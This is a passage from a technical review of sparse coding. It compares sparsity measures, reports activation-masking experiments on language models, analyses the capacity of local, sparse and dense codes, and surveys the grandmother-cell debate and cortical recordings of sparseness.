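| Scaling: multiply everything by a constant | (0, 2, 6, 10) | stay the same | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Rising tide: add a constant to everything | (1, 2, 4, 6) | fall | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Cloning: add an identical copy of the population | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | stay the same | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
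| Bill Gates: make one unit enormously active | (0, 1, 3, 20) | rise | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Babies: add a silent unit | (0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | rise | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Hoyer's measure fails only the cloning test, because its formula contains N separately from *a*. The Vinje–Gallant index fails that test for the same reason. The failure matters mainly for small populations. Cloning a layer of 3,072 units lowers Hoyer's measure by about half a per cent. Hurley and Rickard accept that cloning is a debatable requirement when the number of units is fixed.

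The simpler measures do much worse. L0 passes only scaling and babies, and adding a threshold makes it fail scaling. L1, with its sign reversed so that higher means sparser, passes only rising tide. Dividing L0 by N gives the activity ratio, which passes cloning but still fails Robin Hood and Bill Gates because it doesn't measure differences in strength. It also fails rising tide whenever no activations are zero to begin with.

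Kurtosis, as Hurley and Rickard define it, fails three of their criteria for a sparsity measure. The Robin Hood criterion requires the measure to fall when activation moves from a larger unit to a smaller one, making the two more equal. But moving 0.01 from the second unit of (0.3, 1, 2) to the first raises this kurtosis from 0.656 to 0.659. It also fails cloning, which requires the measure to stay the same when the whole set of activations is duplicated, and babies, which requires it to rise when units with zero activation are added.

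Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index passed all six tests. The Treves–Rolls density was not on the list, but 1 − a passes them too, and the proof is short:

- Robin Hood: moving an amount t from unit i to a weaker unit j leaves the sum unchanged and changes the sum of squares by −2t(rᵢ − rⱼ − t). This is negative as long as t is less than half the difference between the two units, so *a* rises and 1 − a falls.
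- Scaling: the constant appears squared in both the top and the bottom of *a*, and cancels.
- Rising tide: *a* equals 1/(1 + C²), where C = σ/μ. Adding a constant raises μ and leaves σ alone, so C falls and *a* rises.
- Cloning: *a* depends only on the mean and the mean square, and copying the population changes neither.

The other two, Bill Gates and babies, follow from theorems in the same paper. Any measure that passes Robin Hood and scaling also passes Bill Gates, because one can take the same small fraction of every other unit's activation, give it to the strongest unit, and rescale so that the others return to their old values and only the strongest has grown. Any measure that passes cloning as well also passes babies. For 1 − a, this can be checked directly, since adding a silent unit multiplies *a* by N/(N + 1).

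In the journal version of their paper, Hurley and Rickard (2009) identify the pq-mean as a second family of measures that meets all six criteria. With p = 1 and q = 2, the pq-mean is −√a, where a is the Treves–Rolls density, so their result also covers that density. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proved that their PQ Index, which is 1 − √a for the same p and q, also meets all six.

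More than one measure passes all six tests, and those that pass can still rank the same codes differently. For example, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) is sparser than (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) on the Gini index (0.40 against 0.36) but less sparse on 1 − a (0.40 against 0.44). Squaring makes *a* more sensitive to one dominant unit, while the Gini index gives more weight to silent units.

The criteria also don't help with the choice of coordinates. Rotating the vector (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives (7.07, 7.07), which raises *a* from 0.5 to 1, although a linear readout can recover the same information from both. Foldiak and Endres suggest that a code's sparseness could be defined as the highest sparseness that any invertible linear transformation of it can reach. That would be very hard to compute for a large network, and a researcher who wants to interpret individual units cares about the original coordinates.

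### Removing activations from language models

All the measures so far describe a vector without accounting for how the network uses it. A small activation might be useless, or the next layer might depend on it. Szatkowski and colleagues tested this by setting small activations to zero in the feed-forward blocks of language models and checking whether the models still answered questions correctly.

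The top-p rule keeps the fewest units whose absolute activations add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For activations (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and p = 0.7, the rule keeps only the first unit, which holds 71% of the total, and sets the other four (80% of the units) to zero. With p = 0.8, it keeps three units and sets only 40% to zero.

The Treves–Rolls density limits how much top-p can remove. If the mask keeps m units, their activations sum to at least p · Σ rᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they also sum to at most √m · √(Σ rᵢ²). Combining the two gives

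m ≥ p² · N·a

Diao and colleagues use a more general form of this bound to decide how many weights to prune from a network. The bound can be far from the true number. In the example with one unit at 10 and 10,000 at 0.01, the bound for p = 0.9 is 97 units, but top-p has to keep 8,901.

Szatkowski and colleagues applied the mask in every layer with a range of values for p, and recorded the fraction of activations removed and the accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks. They define the critical sparsity as the highest fraction removed at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, so a model that normally scores 70% must still score at least 69.3%.

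They did this separately for each of the four vectors in a gated block, and they call the product of the gate and up-projection outputs the intermediate vector. In a further condition they masked both the input and the intermediate vector, which are the inputs to the block's three matrices. The critical sparsities for pretrained models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Intermediate | Input and intermediate | Gate | Input | Up projection |
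|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 35 | 23 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 40 | 29 | 35 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 53 | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 66 | 53 | 51 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 31 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 35 | 26 | 36 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 39 | 28 | 37 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47 | 37 | 17 | 42 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 41 | 26 | 40 | 36 |
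| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71 | 50 | 40 | 39 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 52 | 37 | 48 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72 | 55 | 48 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 59 | 40 | 54 | 52 |

In all thirteen models, the intermediate vector tolerated the most removal. In ten of them, the gate's output tolerated less removal than the block's raw input, which is surprising because the gate's activation function pushes many values towards zero. The reason is probably that the gate's output is multiplied by the output of the up projection. A small gate value can multiply a large up-projection value, so removing it can remove an important contribution. The intermediate vector is the product of the two, so a small entry there usually makes a small contribution.

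Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, most clearly in Gemma, where the intermediate figure rises from 50% to 74%. The trend is uneven in Qwen, where the figure drops from 71% at 3B to 61% at 7B. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's depth and width don't both increase consistently with model size. The 3B model has 36 layers, while the 7B has 28. Larger models also kept their accuracy at lower values of p, so they needed a smaller share of the total activation as well as a smaller share of the units.

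Effective rank, which is measured without masking, shows the same trend. It estimates how many independent directions the activations use by applying the q = 1 formula from Lopes's family to the singular values of a table of activations instead of to one vector. Relative to the width of the layer, it fell as the Gemma and Llama models grew. But the gate's effective rank was about as low as the intermediate vector's, even though the gate tolerated far less masking, so a low effective rank doesn't reliably predict how much one can remove.

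### How stable critical sparsity is

Critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks within the same model. It tended to be higher on tasks where the model was more accurate, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear rule. Some of the variation may be noise. If a model originally answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly, eight fewer correct answers put it below 99% of its original accuracy.

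Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also raised the intermediate figure for Gemma 3 27B from 74% to 84% and for Llama 3.1 8B from 52% to 62%. But the figure fell in four of the six Qwen models, including a drop from 71% to 60% at 3B, so Szatkowski and colleagues' own results don't support their description of the differences as consistent across architectures.

A comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B shows another way the test can mislead. Under masking, the version trained to reason at length kept its accuracy slightly better on mathematics problems but lost it faster on a test of general knowledge. Masking made its answers longer, and some exceeded the experimenters' length limit, so part of the measured loss came from the limit rather than from missing knowledge.

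Individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, could also lose a large share of their activations. The average share across experts hardly changed from task to task.

LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that produces a whole text at once and refines it in steps, had an average intermediate figure of 68%. Its figures ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, which tests commonsense pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Szatkowski and colleagues compare LLaDA's average with the lower one for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture, but the two averages cover different sets of tasks. On three tasks that they ran on both models, LLaDA's figures were only slightly higher.

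Top-k masking, which keeps a fixed number of units, produced nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as top-p. A rule that keeps every unit above a set fraction of the largest activation did worse in some settings. Szatkowski and colleagues chose top-p because the same values of p work across models, whereas k must be adjusted for each. They regard their figures as a lower bound because they used one p for all layers, and adjusting p for each layer might remove more units.

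Extremely large activations can distort top-p and most of the other measures. Some language models have a few units whose outputs are far larger than the rest, and Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that these caused some unusually high sparsity readings in the gates of Gemma 3 27B. In a layer of 3,072 units with one at 10,000 and the others at 1, the effective number of active units is 1.7, and top-p with p = 0.7 keeps a single unit. The Gini index is less extreme, at 0.76 compared with 0.9994 for 1 − a. It is worth looking at the largest activations and recomputing without them before trusting any of these numbers for a language model.

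### Choosing a measure

Counting nonzero activations is the right way to measure how many units fire, provided that zero means inactive. That holds for ReLU units, sparse autoencoders and nerve impulses in a short time window. For SiLU and GELU networks, a count means little unless the paper also gives its threshold and the typical size of the activations.

The Treves–Rolls density, *a*, is a good default for measuring how concentrated activity is. It passes all six tests, equals the activity ratio when active units are equally strong, and gives an effective number of units when multiplied by the number of units, *N*. The Gini index is a useful additional measure when a few units are extremely active. Hoyer's measure gives no information beyond *a* within one layer and is slightly worse for comparing layers of different widths.

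Only an experiment that removes activations can show how many a network can lose without harming its behaviour. A critical sparsity of 74% for Gemma 3 27B means that top-p could discard that share of its intermediate activations, choosing afresh for each token, before average accuracy on those nine tasks fell by more than 1%. It does not mean that 74% of the activations are zero, or that the same 74% are dispensable for every token.

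## What do local, sparse and dense codes gain and lose?

The density of a code affects how many items it can represent, how many it can show or store at once, and how easily other units can read it. Most of these effects can be worked out by hand for a layer of 100 on-off units.

### How many items a code can represent

If exactly k of N units are active for each item, the number of different patterns is N!/(k!(N − k)!). For N = 100:

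| Active units | Number of patterns | Bits (log₂ of that number) | N·H(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 96.3 | 100 |

A group of 100 binary units can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, patterns if any number of units can be active. Exactly 50 units are active in 8% of these patterns.

The last column gives an upper limit on the information, in bits, that one pattern can carry when the average density is d. Here H(d) = −d·log₂ d − (1 − d)·log₂(1 − d) is the entropy of a unit that is active with probability d. The limit is slightly higher than the value in the third column because it fixes only the average number of active units, so individual patterns can have more or fewer.

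With 100 units, a local code can represent only 100 items, one per unit. Activating five units per item instead of one multiplies the number of possible items by about 750,000. Further increases in density add progressively less capacity. Ten active units provide 44 bits, and going from ten to fifty adds only 52 more. Few systems need the full capacity of a dense code. Foldiak and Endres estimate that giving every moment of a lifetime its own pattern would take only about 40 extra neurons, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Graded units increase capacity further. If each of N units has M distinguishable levels of activity, a dense code has Mᴺ patterns, as Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*.

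### Overlap and interference

Two random patterns, each with k of N units active, share k²/N active units on average, because each of the k active units in one has a probability of k/N of being active in the other. With 100 units, the expected overlap is 0.25 units when five are active, 1 when ten are active and 25 when fifty are active. As a fraction of the active units in either pattern, the expected overlap is k/N, which is the density.

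Overlap between patterns causes interference in learning. Suppose each pattern activates k of N units, and a readout unit learns to respond to pattern A by adding 1 to its weight from every unit active in A. Its response to A is then k, and its expected response to an unrelated pattern B is k²/N. The expected response to B is therefore 10% of the response to A at a density (k/N) of 0.1, and 50% at a density of 0.5.

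Dense patterns lose most of this disadvantage if learning also lowers the weights from inactive units. If weights from active units rise by 1 − k/N and those from inactive units fall by k/N, the expected response to an unrelated pattern is zero at every density. The actual response still varies because the overlap varies by chance. With 100 units, the standard deviation of this response is about 10% of the response to A, whether five, ten or fifty units are active.

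### Showing several items at once

A layer can represent several items at once by activating every unit that belongs to any of them. In a layer of 100 units, five random patterns with ten active units each turn on about 41 units. Five patterns with fifty active units each turn on about 97, so almost any other pattern would also have nearly all its units on and could be mistaken for one of the five.

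Suppose an item counts as present when all of its units are on. If five dense patterns are active at once, an absent dense pattern is wrongly counted as present 19% of the time. For sparse patterns with ten active units each, the error rate is below 0.01%. In a vocabulary of 1,000 items, the dense code would produce about 190 false matches, while the sparse code would usually produce none.

A dense code can represent two patterns at once if the reader has a short list of possible items, because all the units of an absent item will be on less than once in a million times. Foldiak and Endres's statement that a dense code can represent only one pattern at a time is therefore too strong for short lists, but it holds if the code uses most of its capacity. Two random dense patterns of fifty units turn on about 75 units between them, and 5 × 10¹⁹ different fifty-unit patterns fit inside those 75,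 so many absent items would also appear to be present.

Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so an artificial network can represent more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In a toy model published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a layer with two dimensions represented only two of five features when the features were dense, but more when they were sparse.

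### Associative memory

An associative memory stores patterns in the connections between units, so that a cue can bring back a stored pattern. Rolls and Treves (1998), in *Neural Networks and Brain Function*, describe a simple version that Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins introduced in 1969. All connections start off. To link an input pattern to an output pattern, the network switches on every connection from an active input to an active output. If a fraction a of the units is active on each side, one association uses a fraction a² of the connections.

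The memory stops working when nearly all the connections are on, so at a density of a it can hold roughly 1/a² associations. It can hold about 4 at a density of 0.5, 100 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01, if the layer is wide enough for the sparsest patterns to contain a useful number of units.

Networks with adjustable weights need a different calculation. Suppose such a network has stored p patterns, each output unit has C inputs, and someone presents one of the stored input patterns. Each output unit receives a signal from having learned that pattern and noise from having learned the others. For on-off units and the balanced learning rule, Rolls and Treves obtain

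signal/noise ≈ √(C(1 − a)/(p·a))

The *a* in the denominator is there because an output unit changes its weights only for patterns in which it is active. If it is active in 1% of them, the other 99% add no noise. The signal is as large as the noise when p ≈ C(1 − a)/a. More exact calculations for very sparse patterns give, up to a constant factor,

p ≈ C/(a·ln(1/a))

Treves and Rolls found the same dependence in networks of graded units that recall a whole stored pattern from part of it. The capacity of these networks depends on C, the number of connections per unit, rather than on the number of units.

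When the input and output patterns differ, the density that matters is the output's. Rolls and Treves point out that a standard textbook account mistakenly attributes the effect to the input. Their correction fits the calculation above, where interference under the balanced rule was the same at every input density.

The usual example is CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily to one another. *Hippocampal Discoveries* estimates that CA3 in the rat can store about 12,000 memories, assuming a density of 0.1 and about 12,000 such connections per neuron. The formula alone gives 12,000/(0.1 × 2.30), or about 52,000, so the estimate implies a constant factor of about 0.23. With the same factor, lowering the density to 0.01 would raise the capacity to about 60,000 memories. Newer counts of 14,300 connections in rats and 17,500 in humans would raise the estimates in proportion.

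Reducing the density from 0.1 to 0.01 thus lets the network store five times as many memories, but each memory contains less information. An on-off pattern with density a carries at most H(a) bits per unit, which is 0.47 at a density of 0.1 and 0.081 at 0.01. Multiplying by the number of memories gives about 5,600 bits per unit at the higher density and 4,800 at the lower, so the sparser network stores about 14% less information in total.

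This happens because H(a) is close to a·log₂(1/a) when a is small, which cancels the a·ln(1/a) in the capacity formula. Rolls and Treves cite limits of about 0.72 bits per connection for adjustable weights and 0.69 for on-off connections. As patterns become sparser, more of them can be stored, but the total information cannot exceed these limits.

### Reading the code and surviving damage

The simplest decoder for a neural code is a single unit that adds up weighted activations and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. It can separate two groups of activation patterns only if some set of weights puts the sums for one group above the threshold and the sums for the other below it, a condition called linear separability.

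If two units encode four items densely as 00, 01, 10 and 11, a downstream unit that responds when its weighted input exceeds a threshold cannot respond to 01 and 10 only. To respond to both, each weight must exceed the threshold, so their sum must exceed twice the threshold. The threshold cannot be negative, because 00 must get no response, so the sum also exceeds the threshold itself and 11 gets a response too. If each item has its own unit, the downstream unit can respond to only the two wanted items with weights of 1 from those items, weights of 0 from the others, and a threshold of 0.5.

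Part of the improvement comes from using four units instead of two, and a sparse code usually does need more units to represent the same number of items. Foldiak and Endres argue that with sparse inputs a larger proportion of mappings is linearly separable, so a single layer can learn them simply and fast. In a local code, the extreme case, strengthening one item's connections in a single trial is enough to link it to any output. Reading a dense code may require several layers, because it involves taking the whole population into account.

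Local codes are the most vulnerable to damage. If ten of the 100 units die, a local code with one unit per item loses ten items completely. In a code with ten active units per item, each item loses one of those units on average, and the chance that a given item loses five or more is about 1 in 1,500. Giving each item ten units of its own can protect a local code, but the 100 units can then represent only ten items.

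Dense codes can be more robust still. Two random patterns with 50 active units differ in 50 units on average, compared with 18 for patterns with 10 active units. This separation exists only if the code leaves most patterns unused. In a code that uses all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, losing one unit makes each pattern indistinguishable from one other.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

Local codes have low capacity, so it was surprising when researchers using electrodes in the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients found neurons that responded to different pictures of one celebrity but not to about a hundred pictures of other people and things. Some researchers call these concept cells, meaning cells that respond to a single concept. Others saw them as evidence for grandmother cells, and so for a local code.

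A neuron's response to one picture in a hundred doesn't establish either. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions to estimate the fraction of stimuli that a neuron responds to. The most likely range was 0.2% to 1%, with a mean of 0.54% under the stricter threshold for a response.

In an average session, the patients saw 88 pictures. A neuron with an activation frequency of 0.54% has a 38% chance of responding to at least one of them, and 78% of the neurons that respond will do so to exactly one, so most responsive cells would look like grandmother cells even if none were. Assuming that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, Waydo and colleagues calculate that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the region, a typical stimulus would activate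 around five million.

The model by Waydo and colleagues assumes that all neurons have the same activation frequency. It predicts 15.9 responsive units in a typical session, but the recordings averaged 7.9, so the fit is worse than the "very good agreement" they describe. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* fits later data much better by dividing the neurons into two groups. In the hippocampus, 7% of neurons respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% respond to only 0.1%. A neuron that responds to 0.1% of 10,000 objects still responds to ten of them. Waydo and colleagues also allow that the cells may track a few hundred recently relevant things, in which case a neuron might respond to only one or a few.

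Bowers, a psychologist who has long defended grandmother cells, complains in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that critics attack a theory nobody holds. In his version, some neurons each code for one familiar category, such as a well-known person, a word or a type of object. Several neurons may code for the same category, and each may also respond weakly to similar things. Recognition happens when a neuron's firing passes a threshold.

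This version survives some common objections. It requires dedicated cells only for familiar faces, so the brain does not need enough face-recognition cells to assign one to every person on Earth. Bowers also uses the restriction to familiar faces against Chang and Tsao, who reported in 2017 that neurons in monkeys encode human faces along about 50 dimensions, with some 200 cells jointly representing each face. The monkeys did not know the faces, so the experiment could not have detected the cells that Bowers has in mind.

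Allowing weak responses to other things also makes the theory harder to test. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) focus on Bowers's distinction between what a neuron "responds to" and what it "codes for", which they say he never defines. Units in both local and distributed codes can respond to several items, so recordings of activity alone may not be enough to tell the two codes apart. Plaut and McClelland suggest that Bowers's claim is really about knowledge. On this reading, one unit's connections contain what the system knows about one item, so removing the unit would remove that knowledge.

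They also question the evidence from single cells. In one experiment, one of 850 neurons responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. A defender of local codes can suppose that the other 849 preferred faces outside the set, but the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces.

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the estimate for the medial temporal lobe might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate counts distinct stimuli. If each neuron responded to only one thing, and that thing made up at least 0.2% of everything represented, the neurons could represent at most 500 things.

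Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that local and distributed codes lie on a continuum and that real data rarely allow a clean distinction between them. They prefer to describe a code by a measure of its sparseness rather than by category. They also expect sparseness to vary across the brain, with distributed codes in primary sensory areas and sparser ones in higher areas.

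Measuring sparseness avoids the argument over definitions, but it isn't enough to determine whether a code is local. If every unit responds to 1% of items, the code is local when there are 100 items, because each unit responds to only one, but distributed when there are 10,000, because each unit responds to 100. So we also need to know how many items the system represents, which is hard to establish for a brain.

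In an artificial network, researchers can test a unit on every image the network was trained on. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, tested units in AlexNet, an image classifier, on the 721,536 training images it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most, 59 showed a monarch butterfly, which made the unit look like a monarch detector. But those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all.

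Gale and colleagues found no local units in the three hidden layers they examined, although they sampled only about 60% of the units in two of those layers. Bowers was a co-author, so the result did not come only from critics of local codes.

Other networks do learn local codes. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition* (2014), Bowers and his collaborators argue that selective units help a network keep several items in short-term memory without blending them. Their small recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activity back into itself, learned local units when it had to recall several words at once but not when it learned words one at a time.

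However, the need to hold several items doesn't always produce a local code. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* that an earlier network by Botvinick and Plaut recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code. Local codes are therefore a possible solution for a learning system, but recordings from human brains fit a very sparse distributed code at least as well.

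### Random and explicit codes

All the calculations above assumed random patterns, which have a serious weakness because they don't represent similar items similarly. If a code assigns each item ten of 100 units at random, the patterns for a tiger and a lion share one unit on average, as do those for a tiger and a teapot. With such a code, learning to run from tigers doesn't help an animal respond to a lion.

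Foldiak and Endres contrast this with an explicit code, in which different parts of the pattern stand for different aspects of the item. If the tiger and the lion share seven units for properties such as fur, claws and size, most of what the animal learned about one carries over to the other. Both codes have a density of 0.1, and they differ only in how the patterns relate to the world.

Foldiak and Endres add that the parts of an explicit code should be statistically independent or nearly so, but that independence alone does not make a code explicit. They regard sparseness as a useful guide to the few causes behind a scene, such as the objects in it and their positions, rather than as a goal in itself.

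Overlap between the codes for similar items therefore helps generalisation but also causes interference in memory. Plaut and McClelland report that trained networks tend to learn denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser activity when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with faces and names.

The brain may use different codes in different regions. According to a theory that Bowers and colleagues attribute to McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, the cortex uses overlapping, distributed patterns to generalise, and the hippocampus uses sparse, separate ones to learn quickly. Rolls and Treves suggest that the hippocampal region CA3 may need the dentate gyrus to make patterns less alike before CA3 stores them.

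## How sparse are brains and trained networks, and why?

Published estimates of the share of cortical neurons active at one time range from below 1% to about 10%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how studies define "active". Each group of experimenters chooses its own threshold because a neuron's firing rate has no natural cut-off, unlike the output of a ReLU unit, which is either zero or positive.

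### Counting active neurons in the cortex

The lowest figures come from monkeys. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the primary visual cortex (V1) of two awake macaques. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires, then used a microscope that resolves single cells to record 1,225 neurons at once in one monkey and 982 in the other while the animals looked at 2,250 patches of natural images. The experiment therefore measured the response of a large population of neurons to each image, which Földiák had found missing from physiology.

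Tang and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly active if its response exceeded half of its largest response to any of the images. On average, an image strongly activated 6.0 of the 1,225 neurons (0.49%) and 4.1 of the 982 (0.42%).

They also calculated the percentage of images for which each neuron passed the threshold, which averaged 0.49% in one monkey and 0.41% in the other. In each monkey, this average must equal the average percentage of neurons that passed for each image, because both are averages of the same table of ones and zeros. The match therefore doesn't support their claim that lifetime sparseness is comparable to population sparseness.

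Half of a neuron's own peak is a demanding threshold, and it becomes more demanding as the number of images grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an extreme response that raises the peak. A neuron with exponentially distributed responses, which have a moderate Treves–Rolls density of 0.5, would exceed half its peak for about 9% of the images in a set of 100, but for only 1.9% in a set of 2,250. The macaque neurons did so for 0.5% of images, about a quarter of the latter rate, so they were more selective than the exponential reference, though by less than the 0.5% alone suggests.

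The weaker responses also carry information. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen. Using all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other (chance was 0.04%). When only the strongest 0.5% of responses were kept and the rest were set to zero, accuracy fell by about half. This is similar to how researchers mask activations to find a language model's critical sparsity. To reach 99% of its full accuracy, the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other.

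Percentages like these are easy to confuse with index values. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* gives the lifetime sparseness in Tang's monkeys as 0.49 and 0.41, somewhat lower than its own values. The 0.49 appears to be 0.49% of images, misread as 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make a very sparse code look only moderately sparse.

The best-known figures for hearing come from rats. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded neurons one at a time with a glass electrode, which isolates a cell by pressing against it, so their sample also included nearly silent cells. An ordinary metal electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, so experimenters tend to find the more active ones. The rats were awake and heard tones, frequency sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds.

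Hromádka and colleagues called a neuron "well driven" if a sound raised its rate by more than 20 impulses a second, or one extra impulse in a 50-millisecond window. Fewer than 5% of neurons were well driven in any window, whichever kind of sound was playing. About 10% showed a statistically significant increase of any size in response to a tone or sweep, and a smaller share showed a decrease. Half of the neurons didn't respond to any of the sounds they were tested with.

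The rats' neurons also differed greatly in how much they fired when no sound was playing, with the firing fairly concentrated in a few cells. The median rate was 2.8 impulses a second and the mean 4.9, and about 16% of the neurons produced half of all the impulses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, fitted these rates better than an exponential one. For a lognormal distribution, the Treves–Rolls density is the square of the ratio of the median to the mean, which here is (2.8/4.9)², or 0.33.

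### Sparseness along the visual pathway

Willmore, Mazer and Gallant found that lifetime sparseness for natural images did not increase from one area to the next across V1, V2 and V4, three successive areas of the macaque visual cortex. They were testing the idea that the brain recodes its input into ever sparser form. If it did, neurons further along the visual pathway should be more selective, as Quian Quiroga and Kreiman expected.

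Willmore, Mazer and Gallant found that exponential distributions described the responses well in all three areas. Among all distributions of non-negative rates with a given mean, the exponential has the highest entropy, so it can carry the most information for a fixed average number of impulses. They take this as a hint that neurons maximise information within an energy budget, rather than sparseness. That budget seems looser than theorists had supposed, since firing rates during a demanding visual task exceeded the limits theorists had calculated from the brain's energy supply.

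Newer recordings also show a similar distribution of sparseness at two stages of the visual pathway, V1 and V4. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded macaque neurons in both areas and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the model for the neurons it predicted well, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4. They measured lifetime sparseness by the skewness of the predicted responses, which is high when a neuron responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few. In both areas, the neurons formed a continuum from very sparse to not sparse at all.

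The less sparse neurons tended to have a high background firing rate, and one kind of visual feature raised their activity above it while another lowered it. Counting the neurons above a threshold misses the decreases, because a neuron silenced by a stimulus looks the same as one unaffected by it.

It isn't clear why Karantzas and colleagues found so many unselective neurons in V1 while Tang and colleagues found so few strongly active ones. The two studies sampled different cells. Tang and colleagues imaged a single layer near the surface of the cortex, where the cells are small and tightly packed, and they argue that electrodes cannot keep recording from such cells for hours. Karantzas and colleagues used electrodes that ran down through the depth of the cortex. The studies also used different criteria, and nobody seems to have applied both to the same neurons.

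### Do different stimuli activate different neurons?

Field's definition of a sparse distributed code requires the set of active cells to change from stimulus to stimulus. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, point out that the usual measures of population sparseness don't test for this, because they are calculated from the responses to one stimulus at a time.

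To test this, they correlate the population's responses to two stimuli across neurons, then average over all pairs of stimuli. They call the result the pseudosparseness index. It is 0 if different stimuli activate unrelated sets of neurons and 1 if the pattern never changes. In data from seven areas of macaque cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. For 66 neurons in V1, it was 0.78 with both striped gratings and natural images. The neurons that fired most for gratings also fired most for natural images, with a correlation of 0.99 between the neurons' average responses to the two sets.

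Lehky and colleagues conclude that the literature on sparse coding needs another look. But the index is very sensitive to differences in background rate. Suppose five neurons have background rates of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. One stimulus adds 5 to the first neuron and another adds 5 to the third:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
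| Stimulus B | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Each stimulus affects only one neuron, a different one each time, so the responses are as sparse as possible. Yet the correlation between the rows is 0.91, and subtracting the background changes it to −0.25. Lehky and colleagues' own model behaves the same way. When they removed the variation in background rates, the index fell from 0.74 to 0.33, and a wider range of stimuli lowered it further. Some of their highest values, 0.97 and 0.98, come from experiments with only eight stimuli.

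They warn, correctly, that scaling each neuron by its own mean brings the index artificially close to zero. Whether to scale depends on the question. Raw rates show whether the same neurons do most of the firing, which matters for energy use, while changes from background show whether a stimulus activates its own set of neurons, which matters for identifying the stimulus. Hromádka's count of well-driven neurons uses changes from background, and Tang's compares each neuron with its own peak, so a few cells that fire fast for every stimulus can't explain either result. Older studies that computed sparseness from raw rates are more open to that objection.

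### Is the visual cortex optimised for sparseness?

The brain's code can be sparse even if the brain doesn't optimise for sparseness. Berkes and colleagues reasoned that if the visual cortex learns a sparse code from experience, its activity should become sparser as an animal grows up. Testing for this change doesn't require a threshold for how sparse a code must be. They first confirmed that activity in a standard sparse coding model becomes sparser as the model learns. They then analysed recordings from 15 ferrets watching a film. The ferrets ranged in age from about 30 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days.

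The ferrets showed the opposite trend. Lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of inactive units all fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79 respectively. The statistical dependence between neurons also grew with age, although many theories of efficient coding predict a decrease.

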